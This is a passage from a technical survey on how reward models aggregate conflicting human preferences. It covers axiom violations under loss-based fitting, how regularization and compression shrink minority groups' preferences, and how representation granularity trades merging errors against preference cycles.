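Halpern and colleagues explain that fitting a comparison means scoring the preferred response higher and getting the size of the gap right. A lookup table can adjust one gap without changing unrelated ones, but with shared weights, every gap depends on the same few numbers.

Twelve of the fifteen pairs have large feature differences, and the annotators disagree on all twelve. C and its copy differ so little that the weights barely affect the loss on that pair, which is 0.695 with the wrong order and would be 0.693 at a tie. Ranking the pair correctly would require an accuracy weight more than half the length weight, which would raise the loss on those twelve pairs by more than it lowered the loss on this one.

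The result isn't a compromise between the two groups either. Any mixture of the annotators' weight vectors in positive proportions respects unanimity, because if every annotator scores one response higher, the mixture does too. An equal mixture of $(1,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ points along $(0,1)$, which puts all the weight on accuracy. No mixture points along $(1,0)$, the direction that the fit approaches. The loss function doesn't take the annotators' weights as input, and nothing in it restricts the fit to mixtures of them.

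### The theorem and a correction to its proof

Ge and colleagues' theorem covers many losses besides Bradley-Terry. Let $\ell$ be the penalty for a single choice, as a function of the score gap (the rejected response's score minus the chosen one's). The theorem assumes that some gap has a lower penalty than a tie, and that $\ell$ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. Any rule that fits a linear score by minimizing such a loss violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency.

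The Bradley-Terry, hinge and exponential losses meet these conditions. The condition on ties excludes losses that are as low as possible when all scores are equal, since setting every weight to zero would minimize them.

"Violates" here means that some set of responses and annotators produces the failure. The theorem doesn't show how common such sets are. In the plane, the smallest example has four responses. With three that don't lie on a line, a linear score can produce any gaps between their scores, as it could for A, B and C, so it respects a unanimous choice whenever the loss has a minimum.

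The published proof contains a sign error, which Nasipuri and colleagues pointed out in October 2026. The proof places the copy of C at $(-\varepsilon, \delta\varepsilon)$ with $\delta$ less than 1, and gives the majority the weights $(1,1)$. The majority's value for the copy is then negative, $-(1-\delta)\varepsilon$, so these annotators prefer the original and there is no unanimous choice to overrule.

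The theorem still holds, because giving the majority the weights $(1, 2/\delta)$ makes the copy worth $\varepsilon$ to them and keeps the rest of their ranking as the proof requires. For the Bradley-Terry loss with a two-thirds majority, moving the copy to $(-\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon)$ is enough, as in the example above.

### More flexible scores

Polynomial scores of any fixed degree can still violate both requirements, even when the annotators are linear. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves this for any loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at a tie. Two features and three annotators are enough to produce the violations.

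In the construction, two annotators care only about the first feature and one cares only about the second, and nobody dislikes either feature. But among the responses in dispute, every gain on one feature comes with a loss on the other, so the annotators are split on each pair. The proof first finds the best scores for these responses as if each could be set freely. It then positions the responses so that the function $-x-y$ produces exactly those scores, and includes enough responses that no other polynomial of the allowed degree does.

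The fitted score therefore falls as either feature rises. The proof then adds a near-copy of one response that is slightly higher on both features. All three annotators prefer the copy, but it gets a lower score than the original.

A score of higher degree can also overrule a unanimous choice, but the example needs more responses. For degree $k$ it needs $k(k+1)+2$, which is 4 for a linear score and 112 for degree 10.

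Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, using the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero). The result covers only unanimity and assumes a limit on the size of the network's parameters. For each width, they show that unanimity can fail at some finite limit, but not that it can fail at every limit.

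The number of responses in this construction grows with the cube of the network's width, from 1,683 for ten hidden units to about 188 million for 500. The proof doesn't minimize this number, so smaller counterexamples may exist. Still, the theorem by itself is weak evidence that a wide network trained on an ordinary dataset will fail in this way.

The developer's hope is also partly right. Both theorems fix the class of functions before choosing the responses. With a fixed dataset, however, a developer can enlarge the class until every response in the data effectively has its own score. The lookup table's guarantee then holds for those responses, but not for new ones.

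### Changing the voting rule

Training on majority votes satisfied both requirements when the reward model was a lookup table. With a linear score, this training still satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but it can violate unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule based only on which response wins each majority vote can do so.

Their proof uses another compromise that beats each of its rivals but lies inside the set of responses, so some rival has to rank above it. For each rival, they construct a group of five annotators who all prefer the compromise to that rival. Every group produces the same majority results, so a rule that uses only those results gives every group the same ranking. Whichever rival it puts on top, one group unanimously prefers the compromise to that rival.

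Minimizing disagreements can also overrule a unanimous choice. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices, and it satisfies unanimity when all rankings are available. Ge and colleagues show that it can violate unanimity when restricted to rankings that a linear score can produce. The exact form of the sign estimator also minimizes the number of contradicted choices, so it has the same weakness with linear utilities.

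The proposed alternative is leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills first place with the first response in Copeland order that some weight vector can rank on top while keeping every unanimous pair in the agreed order. It then fills second place the same way, with the first choice fixed, and continues down the list.

This rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It always ranks a response first if most annotators do, and a winning response still wins if an annotator moves it up in their ranking. In the six-answer example, the rule returns the thorough readers' ranking. The hurried readers get their way only on C and its copy, the one pair on which everyone agrees, and restoring unanimity does no more than this for a minority.

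The rule has several costs:

- Each test of a response is a small optimization problem (a linear program), and the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of responses. For 10,000 responses, that could mean tens of millions of programs.
- Two groups of annotators whose data separately produce the same ranking can produce a different one when the developer merges their data.
- Some weight vector has to satisfy all the unanimous pairs at once. This is certain if every annotator's ranking is linear, but Nasipuri and colleagues object that nobody can check that assumption without collecting complete rankings. If it fails, the rule may return nothing.

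As Ge and colleagues point out, the rule needs only the majority winner of each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings. A developer could estimate these by sampling, but not with one label per pair, as in most of the InstructGPT data. Every recorded pair then looks unanimous, so the rule would have to satisfy all of them.

### Changing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. A comparison affects a linear score only through the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. In the example, the twelve large differences all point within about 45° of one another, while the difference between C and its copy points well outside that range.

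A linear score provably respects unanimity if the feature differences between compared responses cover all directions evenly and all have the same length. The proof also assumes that at least two annotators have different preference directions, and that the loss is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at a tie. The guarantee covers every pair of responses, including pairs nobody has compared.

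The proof relies on symmetry. When the data look the same from every direction, an annotator's loss for weights of a given length depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and the annotator's own, and it falls as that angle narrows. If the fitted weights contradict a direction that every annotator likes, turning them towards that direction without changing their length narrows their angle to every annotator's weights. This lowers everyone's loss, so the original weights can't have minimized it.

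The developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Without this step, unanimity can fail even when the directions are perfectly even, as Hollender and Kraiczy also show with an example in which the lengths vary with direction.

Spreading comparisons evenly across directions is much harder. A representation may have thousands of dimensions, and for many directions there may be no pair of sensible texts that differ in only that way. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest checking for imbalance with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and then reweighting comparisons or collecting more. They leave open how many comparisons this would take. What counts as even also depends on the embedding, as the weights in the clone-robust loss did.

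Pairwise majority consistency can still fail under these ideal conditions, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable there. If two groups weight the features differently, consistency requires the model to follow the first group entirely when its share is 51% and the second entirely when the first group's share falls to 49%. Under the ordinary loss, the model moves gradually between the groups as their shares change, which gives the smaller group some influence.

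### What carries over to large reward models

The theorem applies directly only to linear heads on frozen features. Developers usually train the base model along with the head, and Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case. When the features can change, training can enlarge a small difference that everyone cares about, which lowers the loss on that pair. How much this helps in one or two passes through the data is an open question. The head in a model such as *CRISP*'s is still linear in the trained features, so large disputed differences can outweigh small agreed ones. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their results extend to transformers of any fixed architecture with limits on their parameters.

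Neither requirement applies often in a large and varied pool of annotators. The more people judge a pair, the less likely they are to agree unanimously. Pairwise majority consistency requires nothing when majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that, under general preferences, the probability of such a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the pool grows. Halpern and colleagues defend studying unanimity anyway, because a model that violates it goes against the strongest consensus annotators can express.

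Unanimity is more common when there are few voters. Hollender and Kraiczy apply the theory to written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by treating each principle as a voter. If the reward model overrules a unanimous choice in this setting, it gives the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence from real preferences. They sampled 500 groups from a dataset in which the five people in each group ranked the same four statements written by a language model, for a total of 2,000 statements. A frozen text-embedding model supplied 768 features. A linear score fitted to these features with the Bradley-Terry loss reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed, and 22.71% of the pairs with a smaller majority.

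Another linear score on the same features, fitted to limit such reversals, got 0.44% and 1.72% of these pairs wrong. The features could therefore express most of the preferences that the standard fit reversed. These error rates come from the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show which score would do better on new statements. A 2% rate is far lower than a worst-case theorem might suggest, even with frozen features, where the theorem applies most directly.

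## How regularization shrinks some groups' preferences more than others'

In Nasipuri and colleagues' test, the standard fit reversed many preferences that its features could express. Such reversals can happen when a penalty, early stopping or disagreement in the data limits the size of the weights. This limit most hurts people who care about features that rarely differ, or differ only slightly, between the responses in a comparison.

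### Weight as a budget

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a limit on the weights can reverse a preference even when there is only one annotator, so nobody can outvote them. To put labels and numbers on their example, suppose the two features are a reply's length and its courtesy, both relative to a reference reply B at (0, 0). Reply A is longer than B, at (1, 0). Reply C is slightly shorter and slightly more courteous than B, at (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator's weights are (0.5, 1), so they value A at 0.5, C at 0.05 and B at 0, and rank the replies in that order.

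Now suppose the fitted weight vector must have length 1. The annotator's own weights, scaled to that length, are (0.447, 0.894), and they rank all three replies correctly. But the weights with the lowest loss are about (0.998, 0.055), which put B above C.

| Choice | Loss with the annotator's own weights | Loss with the best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| A over C | 0.512 | 0.289 |
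| C over B | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| Total | 1.677 | 1.344 |

Moving weight from courtesy to length lowers the loss by 0.40 on the two comparisons with A and raises it by only 0.07 on the comparison between B and C, because B and C have nearly the same features. Without the limit on the weights, this trade-off would disappear, since multiplying the annotator's own weights by a large number predicts all three choices almost perfectly. In this example, the correct order returns once the weight vector's permitted length exceeds about 4.3.

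Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a finite budget, which goes mainly to comparisons in common directions or with long feature differences.

Disagreement among annotators limits the weights in a similar way, even without a penalty. When annotators split 60–40 on a pair, the average loss is 0.67 at the best gap but 2.0 at a gap of 5. If every change of weights alters the gap in at least one disputed comparison, the weights can't grow very large without raising the loss. This is how the fit to the six answers could go against a unanimous choice without a penalty.

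Evenly split comparisons constrain the weights most. Near the reward gap that minimizes the loss, the curvature of the loss is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the squared length of the feature difference, where $p$ is the majority's share. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90% majority. Disagreement doesn't limit the weight of a feature that changes only in undisputed comparisons, but an explicit penalty does.

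### How much of a preference survives a penalty

A simplified calculation illustrates how uneven a penalty's effect can be. Suppose the features vary independently across comparisons, and the difference in one of them averages zero with variance $s^2$. Let $w_0$ be the weight that the fit would give this feature without a penalty, and $w$ the weight it gives with one. For small score gaps, the average loss is approximately

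$$\log 2 + \frac{s^2}{8}\big(w^2 - 2w_0 w\big).$$

Adding a squared penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{s^2}{4}(w - w_0) + \lambda w = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{s^2}{s^2+4\lambda}\,w_0.$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, a feature with variance 1 keeps 83% of its weight, and one with variance 0.04 keeps 17%. A feature can have variance 0.04 because it differs by 0.2 in every comparison, or because it differs by 1 in 4% of comparisons and not at all in the rest. The penalty therefore greatly shrinks the weights of both features that differ slightly and features that rarely differ.

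The fraction doesn't depend on the group's size. For small gaps, $w_0$ is the average of the annotators' own weights, so a group that makes up 90% of annotators and one that makes up 10% both lose five sixths of their influence on the second feature. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't reduce this shrinkage if $\lambda$ stays fixed relative to the average loss.

Suppose the first feature is directness and the second is courtesy, and that without a penalty the model would predict a 60–40 split for a typical difference in either. With the penalty, it predicts 58–42 for directness and 52–48 for courtesy. The penalty can also change which reply gets the higher reward. If one reply is more courteous than another by a typical amount and less direct by half a typical amount, its reward is 0.20 higher without the penalty and 0.10 lower with it.

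Early stopping can shrink weights even more unevenly. In the same approximation, plain gradient descent starting from zero reaches a fraction $1-e^{-s^2t/4}$ of the unpenalized weight after training time $t$. When the weight on directness has reached 83% of its unpenalized value, the weight on courtesy has reached only 7%. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's steps, can narrow this difference.

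A developer with fixed features could divide each one by its standard deviation before the fit, and both would then keep 83%. This would also magnify features that vary little because they are mostly noise. When training also changes the base model, there is no fixed list of features to rescale.

Hollender and Kraiczy propose dividing each comparison's feature difference by its length to protect unanimity. This helps with subtle differences but not with rare ones. Their guarantee also holds for unequal lengths, as long as the lengths stay within bounds and their variation is unrelated to the direction of the difference and to the annotator. But subtle differences, such as those in courtesy, may well be shorter than others, which would break that condition.

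### When a penalty merges the users

Reward models that learn something about each user can also lose preferences through a penalty. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an encoder network to summarize a user's past choices $D$ as a normal distribution $q(z \mid D)$ over a latent vector $z$. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input, so it can score the same response differently for different users. Training maximizes

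$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{choices} \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The second term penalizes the distance between the user's distribution and a standard normal distribution that all users share (the prior). It is zero if the encoder ignores the choices and returns the prior for everybody. Then $z$ is only noise, and the reward model in effect scores responses the same way for every user. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

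Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, identified the problem in preference learning. They first simulated users who agreed on the best and worst of four pets but disagreed about dogs and cats. With Llama-3.2-3B as the base model, VPL separated the two types of user and predicted 99.7% of choices. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted only 75.3%.

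They then used a harder dataset with varied prompts. Each simulated user had one of two or four goals, such as helpfulness or honesty, and chose the response that GPT-4 had rated higher on that goal. When plotted, the users' latent vectors formed a single cluster. Kim and Kim suggest that this happened because choices between complex texts are hard to compress into one vector, and because the reward model already has access to the whole prompt and response, so it can predict many choices without $z$.

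One test for collapse creates an imaginary opposite of each user by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every comparison. The swap reversed the sign of the latent distribution's mean in a run that worked, but left the mean unchanged in a collapsed run. The variance stayed the same in both. Another measure is the share of latent dimensions that are active, which are those whose mean varies noticeably across the evaluation data.

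Swap-guided preference learning uses the test as a training signal. It adds a loss that pushes the means for a user and their opposite to mirror each other and their variances to be equal. A series of learned transformations then gives the latent distribution a more flexible shape, handling the part of the encoder's output that reverses under a swap separately from the part that doesn't. Finally, $z$ rescales and shifts the representation of the prompt and response, so that a clear signal about the user has a larger effect on the score.

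The results with Llama-3.2-3B were:

| Goals among users | $\beta$ | VPL: active dimensions | VPL: accuracy | Swap-guided: active dimensions | Swap-guided: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.0000003 | 0% | 62.0% | 73% | 62.6% |
| Two | 0.000003 | 88% | 62.4% | 93% | 63.3% |
| Two | 0.00003 | 14% | 62.3% | 70% | 62.7% |
| Four | 0.0000003 | 0% | 56.9% | 77% | 61.5% |
| Four | 0.000003 | 0% | 57.0% | 82% | 61.6% |
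| Four | 0.00003 | 0% | 57.0% | 77% | 61.6% |

An ordinary reward model with one score for everybody reached 62.3% accuracy with two goals and 57.1% with four, so VPL's added components barely improved accuracy. The penalty can't fully explain the collapse, because with two goals the collapse was complete at the smallest $\beta$ and absent at a value ten times larger. Active dimensions also may not be useful. With 88% of them active, VPL was only 0.1 points more accurate than the ordinary model.

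Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that the mirror-image loss isn't essential. With four goals and Llama-3.1-8B, the loss alone left every dimension inactive. The transformations alone reached 59.1% accuracy, and adding either the loss or the last step raised this to 62.1%.

Reward models can be especially inaccurate for users with unusual preferences. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested VPL on data where the minority was the 15% of users with the least common preferences. VPL predicted 86.7% of the majority's choices but only 50.3% of the minority's, which is about chance. An ordinary reward model got 56.7% for the minority. On a second dataset, both models were right about minority users only 31% of the time, well below chance.

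This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of VPL's penalty, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to imbalanced data. The minority's preferences do seem to have been expressible, since a different personalized model predicted 70.3% of the minority's choices on the first dataset. After further training on minority data alone, it predicted 86.7%, but its accuracy for the majority fell from 89.3% to 74.5%.

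Zhao and colleagues also tried a regularizer meant to reduce disparities between users. With it, minority accuracy was one point higher than the same personalized model's on the first dataset and half a point lower on the second. Their own method trains a specialist model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's score gaps. It reached 75.0% and 74.5% accuracy for the two minorities without lowering accuracy for the majorities.

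### Measured effects on subgroups

No published experiment appears to have varied only the amount of weight decay, early stopping, low-rank fine-tuning or compression in a reward model and compared its accuracy across groups of annotators. The available evidence comes from reward models scored by type of prompt and from other kinds of models scored by group.

The closest test of training length is in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models. For one model based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a second pass through the training data raised the average score only from 63.4 to 63.7, but the safety score fell from 88.0 to 78.4 and the score on prompts with several correct answers rose from 47.5 to 62.4. Training length can therefore shift accuracy from some kinds of prompts to others while the average barely changes. It is unknown whether it also shifts accuracy between people, and the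 training preferences in this case came from GPT-4o.

The evidence on weight decay is mixed. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained language models on film reviews with different amounts of weight decay. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the average training loss from 0.051 to 0.068. When the average gave equal weight to every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, however rare, the loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163. This fits the shrinkage calculation, in which rare features lose the most. But the models mostly lost confidence rather than accuracy, which fell only from 98.8% to 98.7%.

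*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that a tuned penalty on the squared size of the weights usually changed fairness measures by less than 0.5%. A penalty on their absolute size sometimes widened gaps, particularly where subgroups were unequal in size.

Other tests on vision models found larger effects in both directions. In *Rank2Replace* (2026), raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased accuracy on the worst-served group from 51.1% to 60.5% for one training method. At the same learning rate, the same change lowered that accuracy from 58.3% to 49.3% for Group DRO, a method designed to protect the worst-served group. At a lower learning rate, more weight decay helped Group DRO too. In *Elastic Representation* (2025), a stronger penalty on the representation steadily raised accuracy for minority groups, eventually above the average.

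These results only partly apply to reward models. In image classification, every picture has a right label, and the model often does badly on a minority group because it relies on a shortcut that works for the majority. A penalty that weakens the shortcut can help the minority without making the model mislabel other groups' pictures. But when annotators want different responses to the same prompt, a reward model that gives each response a single score can't satisfy all of them.

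Research on compression has a longer history. Hooker and colleagues showed in 2020 that compressing an image classifier could barely change its overall accuracy while adding many errors on a few under-represented examples, as Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar recount in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026). Such findings supported judging models by their worst-served group. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) measured how badly a language model predicted tweets as the researchers deleted more of its weights. Increasing the share of deleted weights from 10% to 60% multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.3 for tweets in African American English and by 2.0 for tweets in white-aligned English.

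Kolluri and colleagues' own experiment is the nearest parallel to a reward head on a frozen base model. Their speech recognizer connects a frozen speech encoder to a frozen language model through a small trained network. They removed the encoder's top layers two at a time and retrained the small network after each removal. Removing the top two layers lowered the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised the rate for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. With eight layers removed, the error rate was 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers, and the gap had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points.

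The researchers then added LoRA, a low-rank fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra parameters. Errors fell for every group, but the ratio between Black and Asian speakers' error rates grew at every depth. The researchers trained each configuration only once, and on a second dataset the gaps between accents didn't clearly widen as they removed layers. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) likewise describes LoRA's effects on subgroups as mixed, depending on the size of the update, the base model's biases and the data.

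Rarity doesn't always predict what compression removes. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 methods on three language models and found that the models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on well-known facts than on obscure ones. An overall bias score could also stay level while stereotypes about some demographic groups became stronger and those about others became weaker. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a similar result by Hua and colleagues for 50 models stored at reduced precision, where average bias changed by less than 2% but differences between groups reached 18.6%. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that reduced precision slightly increased stereotypes and unfairness, mainly under aggressive compression.

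### Why weak regularization can also fail minorities

Removing the penalty would help a group with plenty of data, but it can hurt people with very little. Suppose one user gives the courtesy feature from the illustration a weight of 1 and has made only 20 comparisons. In the same approximation, an unpenalized estimate of that weight has a standard error of about 2.2, so it has the wrong sign about a third of the time.

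For a true weight of 1, the penalty that minimizes the expected squared error is $\lambda = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons this is 0.05, the value that left courtesy with 17% of its weight. With 20,000 it is 0.00005, and courtesy keeps 99.5% of its weight. A penalty that suits one person's data can therefore be far too strong for a pooled dataset.

Overfitting is a practical problem for reward models. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on Cohere's language model, says that reward models memorize so much of their data that a second pass through it causes a "catastrophic collapse in performance". *RewardBench 2* reports that two passes sometimes gave better results, so the right amount of training varies. Kolluri and colleagues halved the LoRA setting they had used for English and Dutch because it overfitted on their small Danish dataset.

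Protecting small groups can require more regularization. *STaR-DRO* (2026) gives extra weight to groups with high losses, which makes it easier for a model to overfit a few examples. It recommends stronger weight decay in many cases where groups are numerous and have few examples each. Models with separate weights for each user can also overfit. LoRe, for example, does so when users supply few comparisons.

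Kim and Kim also present VPL's penalty for departing from a common prior as protection against overfitting. Their swap-guided method keeps this penalty and adds a separate incentive to tell users apart, but it still needs data about each user. When they gave it only two to four comparisons per user in the four-goal test, its accuracy with Llama-3.2-3B fell from 61.6% to 58.1%, just over one percentage point above the ordinary reward model's.

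## How finely the representation separates responses

A penalty can shrink a feature's weight only if the representation contains that feature. When two responses have the same vector, no reward head can score them differently. Separating more responses may therefore serve annotators better, but in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart argue that it also brings out disagreements that no single score can fit.

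### One feature or two

Their example has three responses and two binary features. Response A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). Two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Mira, Jonas and Tess produce these shares if they rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, respectively.

A representation that keeps only the first feature gives A and C the same vector. They must tie, so the model predicts that 50% of people prefer C to A, when 67% do. Keeping both features separates all three responses, but then the cycle gets in the way. To predict a two-thirds share, the preferred response has to lead by $\log 2$, about 0.69. The gaps in any score cancel around a loop:

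$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + \big(r(B)-r(C)\big) + \big(r(C)-r(A)\big) = 0.$$

The three score gaps needed to match the votes add up to $3\log 2$, about 2.08, so no score can match all three pairs. The best fit gives every response the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

The best fit with one feature makes the same predictions. A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B and C wins one third, so A and C merged win half of theirs. In this example, adding the second feature leaves the fit equally bad, but for a different reason.

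### Splitting the loss in two

Let $\bar p(y,y')$ be the pooled share who prefer $y$ to $y'$. Let $\tilde p_\varphi(y,y')$ be the average of that share over all pairs of responses that the representation $\varphi$ maps to the same two vectors. This is the best prediction anyone could make from the vectors alone. The extra loss from predicting a share $q$ when the true share is $p$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

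$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the loss of a model that predicts every pooled share perfectly. Dong and colleagues prove that any reward model built on $\varphi$ has an excess loss of

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\varphi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(\tilde p_\varphi\,\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

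The embedding loss comes from merging responses that people treat differently, and the agreement cost comes from having to express the remaining shares as differences between scores. The split is exact because the model makes the same prediction for every pair of responses with the same two vectors, so how well that prediction fits depends only on the average share over those pairs.

Scores can fail to match preference shares even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. If 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, the majorities consistently rank A first, B second and C third. But scores that match the first two shares predict 69% for the third.

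### Whose preferences each choice loses

Suppose 100 annotators judge the same three responses. Forty rank them as Mira does, 33 as Jonas does and 27 as Tess does. Then 67 prefer A to B, 73 prefer B to C and 60 prefer C to A. If all three pairs are equally common, the possible representations give these results:

| Features kept | Merged responses | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Fitted ranking |
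|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 0.063 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| First | A and C | 0.062 | 0 | B, then A and C tied |
| Second | B and C | 0.061 | 0 | A, then B and C tied |
| Both | None | 0 | 0.057 | A, B, C |

With the first feature alone, Jonas's group gets its favourite, although 67 people prefer A to B. The model averages A's good results against B with C's bad ones, which together win only 47% of their comparisons with B. With the second feature alone, Mira's group gets its favourite, but the model can't represent the 73–27 preference for B over C. With both features, A comes first by about 0.01, even though 60 people prefer C to A.

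The winner thus depends on the features, even though nobody changed their vote. The four models have such similar losses that a developer who looked only at the losses would see little difference between the models.

Merging responses can also erase a difference people care about without adding to the embedding loss. Suppose half the annotators want a criticism stated bluntly and half want it stated courteously, and the two versions do equally well against other responses. Merging the two versions leaves every pooled share the same, so the embedding loss is zero.

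Training to reduce the loss also does very little to preserve distinctions that matter to few people. If a tenth of annotators all prefer one version and everyone else is evenly split, the pooled share is 55%, and merging the versions adds only 0.005 to the loss on that comparison. If everyone preferred that version, merging would add 0.69. For a small group that makes up a share $s$ of annotators, merging adds about $s^2/2$, so a group half as large has a quarter of the effect.

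Dong and colleagues also show that merging close responses can't change the predicted shares by much if each annotator's utility changes gradually with the distance between responses. But they suggest a distance like the number of edits needed to turn one text into another, and a small edit, such as adding "not" or changing a form of address, can matter a great deal to some readers.

### Can a finer representation fit worse?

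The main theorem in the paper is a lower bound on the excess loss. Let $e_d$ be the average squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p_\varphi$ for a representation with $d$ dimensions. For any margin $\delta$ between 0 and ½,

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* \;\ge\; 2e_d + \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}\right)^2 \bar P_d^{\,\delta}.$$

Here $\bar P_d^{\,\delta}$ is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority, calculated from the shares that remain after merging, is at least $\tfrac12+\delta$. Cycles that include a very lopsided majority count for less. As the representation becomes finer, $e_d$ can only fall. The cycle term has a lower bound that can only rise, though Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the term itself might not rise.

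The bound holds for any representation if the model's prediction for a pair is never more lopsided than the share $\tilde p_\varphi$. The standard fit to the five people and three colours breaks this condition, which the paper calls mild. It predicts that 78% prefer blue to green, when 60% do.

The two claims about finer representations depend instead on nesting, which means any two responses that look the same in $d+1$ dimensions also look the same in $d$. Nesting holds if each added dimension leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

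In the original example with two-thirds majorities, the excess loss on comparisons between different responses is 0.057 with either representation. The lower bound is 0.056 with one feature and 0.018 with both, so it is tight for merging and loose for cycles. A version for DPO has $8e_d$ in place of $2e_d$. This appears to be a mistake, because it would raise the one-feature bound to 0.22, well above the actual loss.

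When representations are nested and the head is unrestricted, adding dimensions never raises the lowest achievable total loss, because a finer representation can reproduce any score that a coarser one allows by giving the newly separated responses equal scores. Dong and colleagues' conclusion that both the smallest and the largest representation can be suboptimal is therefore too strong for the total loss. The agreement cost can grow, but by no more than the embedding loss falls, as it does in the table. A developer with enough data and a good fit has no reason to merge responses just to hide a cycle.

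### What the experiments found

In the experiments, total loss was nevertheless often lowest at an intermediate dimension. For the synthetic data, Dong and colleagues created several types of annotator, whose utilities combined a consistent ranking, a cyclic part that varied between types, and noise. They used random projections to turn each item into a binary code and varied the dimension by keeping only the first $d$ bits. They then fitted one Bradley-Terry score to each group of items with the same code.

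They also used three real datasets: people's ratings of jokes (Jester), their rankings of kinds of sushi (Sushi), and human judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). They took the representations for all three from a pretrained sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and repeated the Jester and Sushi tests with a second encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2.

In each case, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the dimension increased. The researchers say the best dimension depends on the dataset and give no figure for it.

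Since the best possible fit can't get worse as nested representations become finer, any rise in the total must come from the fitting procedure or from estimation error. The scores were fitted by gradient descent with a shrinking step size. When a large group of items splits into smaller ones, each score appears in fewer comparisons and changes more slowly, so the fits for the finest representations may have been the furthest from finished. The DPO results have another explanation. The researchers took the scores implied by a fixed language model, which they hadn't trained on these preferences, and averaged them within each group. Averaging can remove errors from scores that fit the data badly.

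The datasets are also very different from those used to train reward models. The standard Jester collection has 100 jokes, Sushi has at most 100 kinds of sushi, and MT-Bench has 80 sets of questions. Only MT-Bench contains responses written by language models. The name of a sushi also gives a sentence encoder little information about why people like it. Because the researchers measured the losses on the full datasets, the results don't show how finer representations affect predictions for new responses, where overfitting could be a reason to prefer a coarser one.

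### Training the representation and the score together

Developers usually train the base model and the head together, but Dong and colleagues doubt that this settles the balance automatically. They model training as a series of rounds. In each round, the developer fits the representation and the score $r$ to the current responses. An update then multiplies the language model's probability of producing each response by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the update. The next round uses the new mix of responses.

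For a given representation, the embedding error changes between rounds by the covariance between how badly the representation captures a pair and how much more common that pair becomes. The error grows if the high-scoring responses are also the ones the representation separates poorly. The same formula, applied to triples instead of pairs, describes how common cycles become. Fitting the current data controls neither covariance. In a ten-round test on synthetic data, the embedding error and the total loss rose, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the dimension.

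The paper also proves that this process can settle only where every remaining response has the same score. This isn't necessarily a failure, since the scores are also equal when the language model has converged on a single best response. The argument applies when the supply of responses is changing. On a fixed dataset, joint training lowers the total loss but isn't guaranteed to minimize it. It also lowers only the average loss, to which the distinctions made by a small group contribute very little.

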